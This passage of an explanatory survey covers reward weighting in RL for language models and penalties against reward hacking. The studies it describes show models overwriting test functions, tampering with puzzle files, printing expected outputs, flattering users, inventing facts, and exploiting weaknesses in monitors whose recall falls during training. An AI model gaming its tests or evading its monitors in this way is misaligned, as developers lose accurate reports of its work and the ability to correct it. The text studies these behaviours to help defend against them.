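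Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. Leaving out this step can't restore the balance within a group, because dividing every advantage by the same number doesn't change the correlations. Liu and colleagues tested this version on a tool-use task where the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct improved at choosing tools, but none of its test answers had the right format, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO and 81% under GDPO.

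### When one objective is easier

Even if both rewards vary equally, the policy may learn one much sooner than the other. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on competition mathematics for 500 steps. The model earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Under both GRPO and GDPO, it earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more strongly under GDPO. Under GRPO, correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest responses in each batch grew sharply.

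A natural remedy is to reduce the weight on length. The researchers tried this with the larger DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased that share.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty, and a break-even calculation helps explain it. Let w be the weight on length. A long answer loses w, so it raises the expected reward only if thinking longer raises the chance of a correct answer by more than w. At w = 0.5, a problem the model solves 30% of the time within the limit would need a success rate above 80% without it. Few problems are likely to allow such a large gain. The policy may therefore have been optimizing the weighted reward correctly, and the mistake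 was to expect a weight of 0.5 to make length a minor concern.

GRPO can also cancel the weight. If every response in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and standardising within the group removes any weight on that difference. This can't fully explain the experiment, because the weights also had little effect under GDPO, which applies them after standardising, and because the trainer used a sampling method that normally discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

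Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only for correct answers. The table shows results on AIME for the 7B model, with a weight of 1 on length.

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length always rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
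| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Under the conditioned reward, a short answer's expected reward is (1 + w) times its chance of being correct, and a long answer's is its chance of being correct. A long answer therefore always has the higher expected reward on a problem that the model can't solve briefly, while a short one does on easy problems. The results fit this pattern. With GDPO, 12.3% of answers exceeded the limit on AIME, but only 1.4% did on MATH, an easier benchmark. Lowering the weight on length also now steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

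The same idea could apply to cheating, although Liu and colleagues did not test it. The trainer would give the task reward only if the monitor did not flag the response. In the notation of the break-even rule, an honest attempt would earn s(1 − f) on average and an exploit 1 − q. With a monitor that catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, honesty earns more on any problem the policy solves more than 11% of the time. A flat penalty of 1 needs a success rate above 20%, because it also penalizes failed honest attempts that the monitor flags. The conditioned reward never falls below zero, so the policy gains nothing by leaving a difficult problem blank. For the same reason, it can't deter exploits on problems the policy never solves, where a 10% chance of escaping detection still earns more on average than an honest attempt.

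If the trainer gives an honesty bonus only when the tests pass, an honest failure earns 0 and an exploit earns 1, so the bonus does not encourage honesty on the problems where the model gains most by cheating.

### Rare violations

Ethical violations may be much rarer than overlong answers. If 0.1% of a policy's responses contain a violation, about 98.4% of groups of sixteen responses contain none (0.999^16). Every response in those groups gets the same ethics score, so the ethics objective has no effect on the update from those groups.

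When a violation does occur, separate standardisation makes the response strongly negative. Suppose one response in sixteen scores −1 for ethics and the rest score 0. The mean is −1/16 and the standard deviation is √15/16, so the violation's advantage is

(−1 + 1/16) / (√15/16) = −√15 ≈ −3.87

If the score were −1,000, the mean and standard deviation would both be 1,000 times larger and the advantage would still be −3.87. A trivial lapse and a catastrophe therefore get the same advantage if each is the only violation in its group. With two equal violations in the group, each gets −2.65, and with eight, each gets −1.

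Adding the rewards first preserves some information about severity but creates another problem. In the next table, eight of the sixteen responses pass the task and earn 1. One of those eight also involves a violation and receives the penalty shown. The "task gap" is the difference in advantage between a pass without a violation and a failure.

| Penalty | Violation, rewards added first | Task gap, rewards added first | Violation, standardised separately | Task gap, standardised separately |
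|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.82 | 2.02 | −2.87 | 2.00 |
| 1 | −0.88 | 2.02 | −2.87 | 2.00 |
| 10 | −3.79 | 0.43 | −2.87 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | −3.87 | 0.004 | −2.87 | 2.00 |

If the trainer adds the rewards before standardising them, a small penalty leaves the violation with a positive advantage, so training reinforces it. A very large penalty almost erases the difference in advantage between success and failure in the rest of the group, without pushing the violation's own advantage below −3.87. Standardising each reward separately preserves the task signal but removes the effect of the penalty's size. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that their equal weighting can be a problem when objectives have different priorities, such as safety and style.

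False alarms also matter more when violations are rare. If 0.1% of responses are real violations and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the others, about ten in eleven flags are false. A wrongly flagged response gets the same −3.87 as a real violation when it is the only one flagged in its group, so most of the ethics objective's effect would fall on responses that violated nothing.

Dividing by a fixed scale instead of each group's standard deviation would preserve severity. Ichihara and colleagues tried this on translation, using means and standard deviations from earlier data, and it prevented the collapse almost as well as MO-GRPO did. If only 0.1% of responses contain a violation, however, the standard deviation across all responses is only about 0.03, so a single violation would get an advantage of about −32. A developer would probably have to choose the scale by hand, which brings back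 the problem of setting a weight.

### Weights that adjust themselves

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the developer sets a limit d on the average cost J_C instead of a weight, and the trainer adjusts the multiplier λ on that cost as training proceeds:

new λ = max(0, old λ + K(J_C − d))

The multiplier rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is below it. K sets how fast the multiplier changes. In principle, the trainer can then find the right weight without knowing in advance how much reward the exploit brings.

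To see why this can go wrong, suppose as before that an exploit earns 1 and honest work earns 0.35 on average. The limit is a 10% exploit rate, and the balance is at λ = 0.65, where the two options earn the same. At each step, the exploit rate changes by half of 0.65 − λ, but it always stays between 0 and 100%. Training starts at the 10% limit with λ = 0 and K = 0.5.

| Step | Exploit rate | Multiplier | Exploit rate with a proportional term |
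|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 43% | 0.16 | 43% |
| 2 | 67% | 0.45 | 51% |
| 3 | 77% | 0.78 | 45% |
| 4 | 70% | 1.08 | 33% |
| 5 | 49% | 1.28 | 21% |
| 6 | 17% | 1.31 | 13% |
| 7 | 0% | 1.26 | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1.01 | 9% |
| 20 | 0% | 0.61 | 10% |
| 26 | 20% | 0.68 | 10% |
| 32 | 0% | 0.64 | 10% |

For example, at step 1 the exploit rate is 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.425, and the multiplier becomes 0.5 × (0.425 − 0.10) ≈ 0.16. The exploit rate peaks at step 3, when the multiplier first passes 0.65. But the rate is still far above the limit, so the multiplier keeps rising until it is twice as large as it needs to be. It then takes 14 steps to come down, because the exploit rate can be 90 percentage points above the limit but only 10 below it.

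After that, the exploit rate keeps swinging between roughly 0% and 20%, about every twelve steps. Its average is close to the 10% limit, but the final model could come from any point in the cycle.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain these swings with control theory. The multiplier adds up all past violations, which engineers call integral control. Let e be the exploit rate's excess over the limit, and a the speed at which the policy responds. In continuous time the example becomes

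de/dt = a(0.65 − λ)

dλ/dt = Ke

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²e/dt² = −aKe

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction, which never comes to rest. In more general problems, curvature in the objectives can damp the swings. This example has no curvature because the average reward is linear in the exploit rate. That linearity is also why the best policy switches so sharply under fixed weights. A KL penalty adds some curvature and can help to damp the swings.

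The remedy that Stooke and colleagues propose is a PID controller, a standard device in engineering. It sets the multiplier from three quantities:

λ = K_P × (current excess) + K_I × (accumulated excess) + K_D × (latest increase in cost)

If the result is negative, the trainer uses zero. The proportional term, K_P, makes the multiplier fall as soon as the excess starts to shrink. In the spring equation it adds −aK_P(de/dt), which acts as friction. In the last column of the table, where K_P = 1, K_I = 0.5 and there is no derivative term, the exploit rate peaks at 51% instead of 77% and settles at the limit. The derivative term, K_D, reacts to a rising exploit rate before it reaches the limit.

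Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, where simulated robots earn reward for reaching goals and incur costs for touching hazards. Ordinary multiplier updates caused overshoot or oscillation in most environments. Increasing K_I shrank and eventually removed the swings, but the robots also earned less reward. At K_I = 0.1, the multiplier jumped between extremes, which left the robots little opportunity to learn the task. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation for K_I above 0.0001, and rewards stayed high for values below 0.1.

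The right controller settings still depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every task reward by ten also multiplies the required λ by ten, so the same controller behaves as if its settings were ten times smaller. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by scaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. Learning was then nearly identical for rewards that differed by a factor of 100.

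### Adjustable weights in language models

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied the multiplier method to language models. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then used both to train Alpaca-7B over three rounds. Human reviewers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's, and rated the final model more helpful. The researchers collected new preference data in each round and added prompts from deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers in the later ones, so the adjustable multiplier can't account for all of the improvement.

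A comparison of Safe RLHF with fixed weights is more informative. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, and those of 5 or more, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Safe RLHF did better than either, with GPT-4 as the judge. They didn't try weights between 2 and 5, so a well-chosen fixed weight might have come closer.

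Harmful responses score above zero and harmless ones below, but the limit applies to the average harm score. A policy could therefore offset a few harmful responses by making its other responses even more harmless. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to meet the limit, but used the average because the stricter version is difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning.

*Safe RLHF* has a successor for models that also process images, *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which updates the logarithm of the multiplier:

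ln λ_new = ln λ + αλJ_C

Here α is a learning rate and J_C is positive when the policy exceeds its limit. The formula keeps the multiplier positive, but a very small multiplier grows slowly. With α = 0.1 and J_C = 1, one update raises a multiplier of 1 by about 10.5% but a multiplier of 0.01 by only 0.1%. After a long safe period, a new exploit could therefore spread before the penalty became significant. *Safe RLHF-V* also estimates the cost with a moving average, which reduces noise but adds delay.

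*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses constraints to stop a policy from over-optimizing a flawed reward. The researchers trained GPT-2 on everyday dialogue with two rewards, one for similarity to a reference reply and one for matching its intent. As either reward rose, a separate measure of quality first improved and then declined. They called these turning points proxy points and used them as targets for the rewards.

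The best method held both rewards at their targets while keeping the policy close to the original model. It reached higher quality than fixed weights did and remained more stable when training ran three times as long. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower made the results worse. This is a promising way to limit reward hacking, but finding the right targets requires some access to the true reward or a good substitute for it.

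Moskovitz and colleagues also had to stabilise the multipliers by keeping them within fixed bounds and using little momentum. With more momentum, the multipliers stayed high for too long after the policy had met its constraints. They note that the standard theory guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies visited during training. This guarantee is of limited use because developers deploy one policy, usually the last.

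*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a further complication in GRPO. If the trainer adds the rewards and costs before standardising, the multiplier λ_k on cost k effectively becomes λ_kσ_k/σ, where σ_k is the standard deviation of that cost and σ is that of the combined score. Raising any multiplier can change σ, and therefore the effective weights of the rewards and the other costs.

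Suppose a robot has a task reward with a standard deviation of 0.5 and two uncorrelated costs, for touching lava and for running down its battery, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. If all three multipliers are 1, the effective weights are 0.87 for the task and 0.35 for each cost. Raising the lava multiplier to 5 changes them to 0.44 for the task, 0.88 for lava and 0.18 for the battery. The battery penalty's effective weight in that group has halved, although its multiplier is still 1. If battery violations then become more common, the battery multiplier will rise and reduce the lava penalty's effective weight.

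Girgis and colleagues avoid this by standardising each reward and cost before applying the multipliers. This made training more stable in a small grid world with lava and a battery, where the limit on each type of violation was 1%. They also report better compliance with the limits, without reducing task performance, on a driving benchmark and a mathematics task. But this method no longer optimises the original constrained objective exactly, and it treats mild and severe violations alike when each is the only one in its group.

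*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* tackles the convergence of the final policy directly. It first considers updates in which the policy and the multiplier both respond to each other's previous values. In the simplest case, with step size α and coupling strength c, every step multiplies the distance from the balance point by √(1 + α²c²). This is always greater than 1, so training spirals outwards. The proposed optimistic method predicts the next gradient. In its language-model version, it replaces the multiplier's latest gradient g_t with

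2g_t − g_(t−1) = g_t + (g_t − g_(t−1))

The first term sums to the accumulated violation, and the second sums to the current violation plus a constant. Before the method takes logarithms or applies limits, its update is therefore equivalent to a controller with equal proportional and integral terms. This is very close to the idea Stooke and colleagues tested on robots.

In tests on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, the optimistic method met the safety limit, while ordinary updates produced a less safe model. The researchers chose large step sizes to make ordinary training unstable, so the experiment shows that the remedy works but not that the problem is common. They evaluated both versions with the same reward and harm models they had used in training, so they would have missed any exploit of those models.

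Another approach is to remove the feedback loop. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* describes one-shot methods that use the exact KL formula to calculate the multiplier before training the policy with it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leaves the model unchanged and makes the trade-off during text generation. None of these can oscillate in the way the table shows, but a fixed penalty can still be the wrong size.

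### A faulty controller or a real conflict

An unstable run can result from a faulty update rule, a difficult conflict, or both. One test is to change only the update rule. In the worked example, adding a proportional term stops the oscillation while the rewards, the exploit and the limit stay the same, so the conflict alone did not cause it. If the exploit rate still jumps when the multiplier is frozen, or varies widely between runs as it can with fixed penalties, the controller is not responsible.

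The choice of objective can also make it harder for a controller to maintain the balance. Moskovitz and colleagues tried several objectives with the same two rewards and similar multiplier updates. Training was less stable when the policy had to maximise the rewards while also keeping each below a ceiling. At the ceiling, the multiplier must cancel the incentive to raise the reward further, and a small error in either direction moves the policy away from the target.

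A better controller can't fix the problem when the monitor's false flags alone exceed the limit. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, and the developer allows flags on only 5% of responses. Even if every response is an honest attempt, flags exceed the limit, so the multiplier keeps rising. In the running example, it reaches 3.5, where an honest attempt earns 0.35 − 3.5 × 0.1 = 0 on average, the same as a blank answer. A well-damped controller would settle there, with half of the responses blank.

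## Do penalties suppress exploits in experiments with language models?

Penalties can suppress exploits in small language models, sometimes almost completely. This depends on the size of the penalty, how well the monitor recognises the exploit and, to an uncomfortable degree, the random seed. Several experiments are described in enough detail to check against the break-even rule, which requires the expected extra penalty for an exploit to exceed the extra task reward it brings.

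### Overwriting the tests

Wong and colleagues' coding task first appeared in a smaller benchmark by the same researchers, *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025). They trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps on 992 LeetCode problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the code, but not that the model could replace it. Before training, the model tried to replace the function in 0.09% of responses. Without intervention, it learned the exploit in every run within about 80 to 100 steps.

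After training, the model exploited the loophole on about 79% of test problems, although the researchers had renamed the function to rule out simple memorisation. On another 14%, it solved the problem but also overwrote the tests.

The researchers compared two remedies. A penalty subtracts 3.0, the full reward for passing the tests, from the reward of every flagged response. Screening drops flagged responses from the update. They tried both remedies with five monitors and ran each combination three times. One monitor used the true labels, and two others used the true labels with 10% or 30% of them flipped at random. The fourth was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the fifth was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge.

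With the perfect monitor, the final exploit rate was about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. The probe penalty also kept exploits at 0%, although the probe labelled only about 80% of responses correctly during training. The penalty did worse with the 90%-accurate monitor. The model learned the exploit in one of three runs, and the exploit rate averaged 15%. The judge was right only about half the time, but it caught roughly 85–95% of exploits, and its penalty gave some protection. Screening was less reliable with realistic monitors, since the model learned the exploit in one of three probe runs and two of three judge runs.

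Models trained with the perfect monitor became slightly better programmers than a model trained with no loophole, which surprised the researchers. Less accurate monitors reduced coding skill. The correlation between a monitor's accuracy and the final coding score was 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening. At equal accuracy, screening led to scores about 2.3 percentage points higher than penalties did, probably because a false alarm under screening only discards a good program, while a penalty discourages the model from writing it.

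### All or nothing

Most runs ended either with almost no exploits or with an exploit rate of 40–60%. Across the five monitors, the rate exceeded 20% in four of the 15 screening runs and one of the 15 penalty runs. The theory predicts a sharp split like this when the KL penalty is weak.

The only penalty failure came from the 90% monitor, although by the break-even rule the 70% monitor should have done much worse. At the model's initial solve rate of 20%, the rule requires a penalty of 6.0 for the 70% monitor, twice the one used, and 3.0 for the 90% monitor, exactly the one used. Mixed results are unsurprising for a monitor right at the threshold, but the 70% monitor's success is evidence against the rule, unless 200 steps gave the exploit too little time to spread. Three runs are also too few to rank the monitors, since a method that fails on 30% of seeds would still produce three runs without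 a failure about a third of the time.

The researchers examined the failed run and concluded that the penalty was too small. A caught exploit still earned 0.5 because the code compiled, and a missed one earned 3.5, so exploits averaged

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest program that failed the tests earned 0.5. Training therefore favoured the exploit over failure, even though the monitor caught nine exploits in ten. By about step 100, exploits made up a fifth of all responses. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4.0 would have reduced the exploit's average reward to −0.1. Similarly, under the break-even rule, the penalty must exceed 3.75 on a problem the model never solves, once honest failures that the monitor wrongly flags are counted.

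Screening failed differently. In one probe run, the monitor flagged more and more responses until screening removed over half of them from each update. Correct programs were already rare, so the few exploits the probe missed strongly influenced the updates, and the exploit came to dominate within a few steps. A penalty avoids this problem because flagged exploits stay in the group and push the policy away from the exploit.

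In runs that learned the exploit, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training, while in the others it changed little. This may mean that the policy had learned to exploit the monitor's weaknesses, but accuracy can also fall because the mix of responses changes. A monitor that always catches 70% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of honest programs is 95% accurate when no response is an exploit, but only 75% accurate when 80% of them are. Recall, the share of exploits caught, is a better measure.

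### Ten seeds and less specific monitors

In the follow-up by Wong and colleagues, however, most runs with a probe or judge penalty learned the exploit. These experiments used ten seeds per setting and ran for 400 steps instead of 200.

Longer training may explain part of the difference, but the monitors in the follow-up also had less information. In the 2025 benchmark, the probe was trained on exploits of the same kind of loophole, and the judge's instructions listed overwriting the evaluation function as an example of cheating. In the follow-up, the standard probe was trained on unrelated examples of deception, and the judge, Qwen3 235B, received only a general description of reward hacking. The table applies the break-even rule to the error rates measured before training, using a solve rate of 35% and, again, a penalty of 3.0.

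| Monitor | Exploits caught | Honest responses flagged | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1.95 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 2.44 |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 67% | 3.5% | 3.06 |
| Probe trained on other deception | 51% | 10% | 4.71 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 4.88 |

The rule correctly predicts trouble for the probe and puts the judge just below the threshold. But the simulated 70% monitor matched or outperformed both, although it needed the largest penalty. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the kind of errors each monitor makes. The simulated monitor's mistakes are random, so the policy can't learn which exploits will escape detection. A real monitor's mistakes follow patterns, and its recall can fall during training, which raises the penalty it needs above the figure in the table.

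A comparison of two judges supports the same conclusion. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B both caught about 67% of exploits before training and had similar false-positive rates, so the rule gives them nearly the same threshold. But GLM 5.1, the more capable model, lost less accuracy during training. Runs that used it as the judge ended with less hacking and solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for runs that used Qwen3 235B. Error rates measured before training are therefore only a starting point for setting a penalty.

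Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on exploits from their own environment. It prevented every breakout when they repeated the three runs that had supplied its training data, and it suppressed hacking on seven new seeds. But they tested it only on an easier set of problems, which also reduces the incentive to cheat.

Changing the size of the penalty had roughly the effect the rule predicts. Halving it to 1.5 puts it below the 1.95 needed even with a perfect monitor, and low-weight penalties did not reduce hacking at all. Doubling it to 6.0 suppressed the exploit more effectively. But when the doubled penalty also rose in proportion to the probe's score, 40% of runs degenerated into responses that solved almost nothing. Many of these responses were short, valid programs that did not attempt the problem. They earned little, but the monitor did not penalize them, just as it would not penalize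 a blank answer. Degeneration was rare overall, affecting 12 of the 670 runs.

Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. When the model could initially solve 20% of the training problems, all ten unmonitored runs learned the exploit. When it could initially solve 49%, six out of ten did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easier runs to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems did more than delay the exploit. Because the exploit and its reward were the same in both settings, this is good evidence that the honest success rate affects hacking.

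The extra seeds also changed the result for screening with a perfect monitor. Four of ten runs learned the exploit, although the three earlier runs had shown almost no exploitation. The monitor flagged only responses that both overwrote the tests successfully and failed to solve the problem. Correct programs that also overwrote the tests stayed in training with their full reward, so the model continued to learn to overwrite tests.

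Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two tasks outside coding. In the medical chat task, the original probe caught 18% of flattering answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, so a penalty based on it hardly separated the two. Lowering the probe's threshold, switching from penalties to screening and using easier questions reduced flattery by 22.4 percentage points and accuracy by 1.2 points compared with no monitor. In a biography task that rewarded detail too heavily, the model learned to invent facts. A stronger judge with a lower threshold, together with easier biographies, reduced this by 86.2 points, while the best probe reduced it by only 9.

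### Countdown-Code

Khalifa and colleagues tested smaller penalties, relative to the task reward, in Countdown-Code, an arithmetic environment they published in March 2026. Every exploit there involves editing a file to change the puzzle or its test, so a monitor that compares the files before and after catches them all. With the penalty p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, a response that passes by tampering still earns 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, respectively.

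Khalifa and colleagues applied the penalties to a model that their fine-tuning data had primed to cheat. The data came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model that occasionally altered the test when it couldn't solve a puzzle. They kept every example that passed its test, as developers commonly do, so about 190 cheats (1.2% of the data) remained. Only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without this fine-tuning. Among the fine-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of puzzles by the end of reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated.

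To check whether the share of cheating examples mattered, the researchers varied it while keeping the dataset at 2,000 examples. A higher share generally led to earlier hacking. With Qwen2.5-3B, a 5% share led to an exploit rate of about 19%, and shares of 10% and 20% led to rates of about 45–52%.

They then compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the exploit to the prompts during training and drops the request afterwards.

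| Remedy | Exploit rate | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 | Below 20%, falling faster with larger penalties | Recovers and keeps improving |
| Mild warning in the prompt | Below 20% | About 0.40 |
| Strict warning in the prompt | Below 20% | 0 |
| Inoculation prompting | Near zero without the request | Falls early, then partly recovers |
| Removing cheats from the fine-tuning data | Near zero throughout | About 0.78 |

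Removing roughly 190 examples worked best. This filtering requires someone to check the true reward of every example once, before training starts, while a penalty requires a monitor throughout reinforcement learning. Filtering may be less useful when a model can discover the exploit by itself, as Qwen3-4B did in the coding benchmark.

The penalties also reduced cheating on tasks outside the training environment. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell from 38% without a penalty to 15% as the penalty increased, though the original model's share was 3%. On LeetCode problems, it fell from 14% to 3%. Cheating on these tasks usually meant copying expected answers into the code rather than replacing the test, so the penalty had some effect on a form of cheating that it never directly punished. Another language model judged which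 solutions involved cheating, and its judgements agreed moderately to substantially with those of human reviewers, so these figures are uncertain.

### Why a penalty of 0.25 was enough

The low exploit rates at p = 0.25 seem to contradict the break-even rule, under which honest work should yield more reward only on puzzles that the model solves more than 75% of the time.

The result may not contradict the rule, however. A model that reliably solves 80% of puzzles and cheats on the rest would follow the rule exactly, with an exploit rate of only 20%. A success rate near 80% is achievable, since the model trained on filtered data solved about 78% of puzzles. If the rule holds, the remaining exploits should be concentrated on the hardest puzzles and honest failures should be rare. Exploit rates by difficulty would settle the question, but Khalifa and colleagues don't report them.

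The way GRPO scales rewards probably helps small penalties as well. Khalifa and colleagues sample eight responses per puzzle. If one solves the puzzle and seven tamper with the test, the honest response gets an advantage of +2.65 and each exploit gets −0.38, whether p is 0.25 or 0.75. Even a tiny penalty therefore pushes just as hard towards the honest solution. Its size matters once failures enter the group:

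| Response, in a group of eight | Advantage at p = 0.25 | Advantage at p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| One correct solution | +1.15 | +2.52 |
| Six exploits | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| One honest failure | −2.52 | −1.15 |

At p = 0.25, training still reinforces the exploits in this group, though less than the correct solution, while at p = 0.75 it discourages them. This could explain why all three penalties worked but the larger ones worked faster.

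Timing may also have mattered, because the fine-tuned model began reinforcement learning with an exploit rate near zero and so could improve at the puzzles before cheating became common. Because the model uses the same parameters for every puzzle, discouraging tampering on easy puzzles may also make it less likely on hard ones, just as an exploit learned on one problem can spread to others.

These explanations are all inferences that Khalifa and colleagues did not test separately. If correct, they would help explain why a penalty of half the task reward failed in the coding environment while a quarter was enough here. The coding model solved only about 35% of its problems when it started hacking, so it rarely produced a correct program that could outrank the exploit.

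### Problems with no honest solution

Jiang and colleagues tested weak penalties under harsher conditions. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems, including versions whose visible tests expected a wrong answer, so that no correct program could pass them. They also told the model in the prompt that printing the expected outputs counted as success, and cheating was rare without this encouragement.

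The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a weight λ times a monitor's score between 0 and 1. HACKTRACE, the researchers' own monitor, reads the activations the model produces while writing code. The other monitor, a self-report probe, reads the activations after a fixed exchange in which the model appears to confirm that it responded truthfully. The researchers used 16 seeds for each penalty and evaluated the models on new problems with correct tests.

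| Weight λ | Cheating among passes, HACKTRACE | Cheating among passes, self-report | Honest passes per attempt, HACKTRACE | Honest passes per attempt, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 81.6% | 81.6% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 52.5% | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 38.8% | 23.1% | 20.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 4.4% | 27.4% | 28.5% |

The break-even rule fits the broad pattern well. At λ = 1, HACKTRACE gave successful cheats an average score of 0.89 and failed programs 0.05. A cheat therefore earned 1 − 0.89 = 0.11 and a failure earned −0.05, so cheating was still rewarded more than failing on the impossible problems. With these scores, λ must exceed 1/(0.89 − 0.05) ≈ 1.19 for cheating to earn less than failing. The researchers tried λ = 2 only on problems with correct tests, where the cheating rate was 2–3% with HACKTRACE and 15.5% with the self-report probe.

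At λ = 0.5, HACKTRACE penalized cheats more heavily than the self-report probe did, yet its models cheated more. This result is harder to explain, and Jiang and colleagues offer no explanation.

The figures in the table are averages over the first 120 steps, and some of the intermediate cheating rates did not last. When training continued at λ = 1, the HACKTRACE models stopped cheating altogether between steps 260 and 360, while the self-report models cheated on 50.9% of their passes. The 30% rate at λ = 1 was therefore temporary. At λ = 0.5, cheating with HACKTRACE rose to 94.8% between steps 140 and 240.

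At λ = 10, very large penalties did the harm that the theory predicts. In ten longer runs on problems with correct tests, one version of the self-report probe wrongly gave honest programs moderately high scores. Late in the first 120 steps, the penalty was already taking about 2 points on average from an honest program that passed, twice the reward for passing, so a blank answer earned more reward. Blank answers rose from 41% of attempts at step 120 to 90% at step 360, and honest passes fell to 2.2%. Cheating was also zero at that point, so the training would have looked completely successful if judged by the exploit rate alone. HACKTRACE deducted only about 0.05 points from honest programs, and its models still passed honestly on 21.8% of attempts.

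Jiang and colleagues largely solved the problem by retraining the self-report probe on labels that included failed attempts to cheat. Models trained with the retrained probe kept an honest pass rate of 26.2% late in training.

### Replications and scale

Evidence that penalties can work now comes from more than one laboratory. Michael Clark, an outside user, reports that the 2025 benchmark's code replicates, in a comment on its Manifund funding page, *Mitigating reward hacking through RL training interventions*. The original experiments cost about $7,900 in computing, which small research groups could afford. Jiang and colleagues also found that penalties strongly suppressed cheating in a different environment, and repeated the result with Qwen3-14B. Cheating fell from 95.9% of passes without a penalty to 4.0% with HACKTRACE at λ = 10, where 37.6% of attempts passed honestly.

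A model with 14 billion parameters is still small by current standards. *Steering RL Training* cites concurrent work at Anthropic in which penalties from a perfect monitor worked in a large model, but that work measured whether reward hacking led to broader misalignment rather than the exploit rate.

The tasks are also much simpler than the work developers now give to AI agents. The models write a short program, solve a puzzle or answer one question, and even Jiang and colleagues allow only three attempts of up to 600 tokens each. Most exploits, such as a replaced test function or a printed answer, are easy to see in the final output. In a task that takes hours, an exploit could consist of many steps that each look reasonable, and a penalty at the end would give the model little information about which step was wrong.

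The strongest results also come from monitors that had the true labels, examples of the same exploit, or a precise rule for detecting it. Developers who know an exploit this well can often fix the environment instead, for example by making the test file read-only. A penalty is most useful for exploits that nobody has anticipated. The closest test of this is Wong and colleagues' coding experiment, which used a general-purpose judge and a probe trained on other kinds of deception. In most runs, the model learned the exploit.

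## What happens when game-playing agents are trained with explicit ethics terms?

Text adventure games often reward acts that most people would call wrong. The player reads a scene, chooses an action and earns points for progress, sometimes by stealing or killing. The points are the task reward, and the ethics term is a penalty or filter based on a moral judgement of the action. A harmful act that earns points counts as the exploit, although the game's designers may have meant to reward it.

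### Jiminy Cricket

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, labelled 25 text adventures that Infocom made in the 1980s. Annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking every morally significant scene. Each label records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder scores 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. An agent's immorality score is the total harm it does to others in one playthrough. In walkthroughs by human experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

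The baseline agent, CALM, uses the language model GPT-2 to suggest actions and Q-learning to estimate each action's future reward, Q. The researchers added an "artificial conscience", a language model fine-tuned on everyday moral judgements, which receives each action as a short sentence and scores how immoral it is. In reward shaping, 0.5 is deducted from the reward after a flagged action. Policy shaping leaves the reward unchanged but subtracts 10 from a flagged action's Q-value when the agent chooses an action, which in practice bans the flagged one. The researchers also tested both methods with the true labels in place of the conscience.

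| Agent | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward shaping | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Policy shaping | 1.90 | 3.64% |
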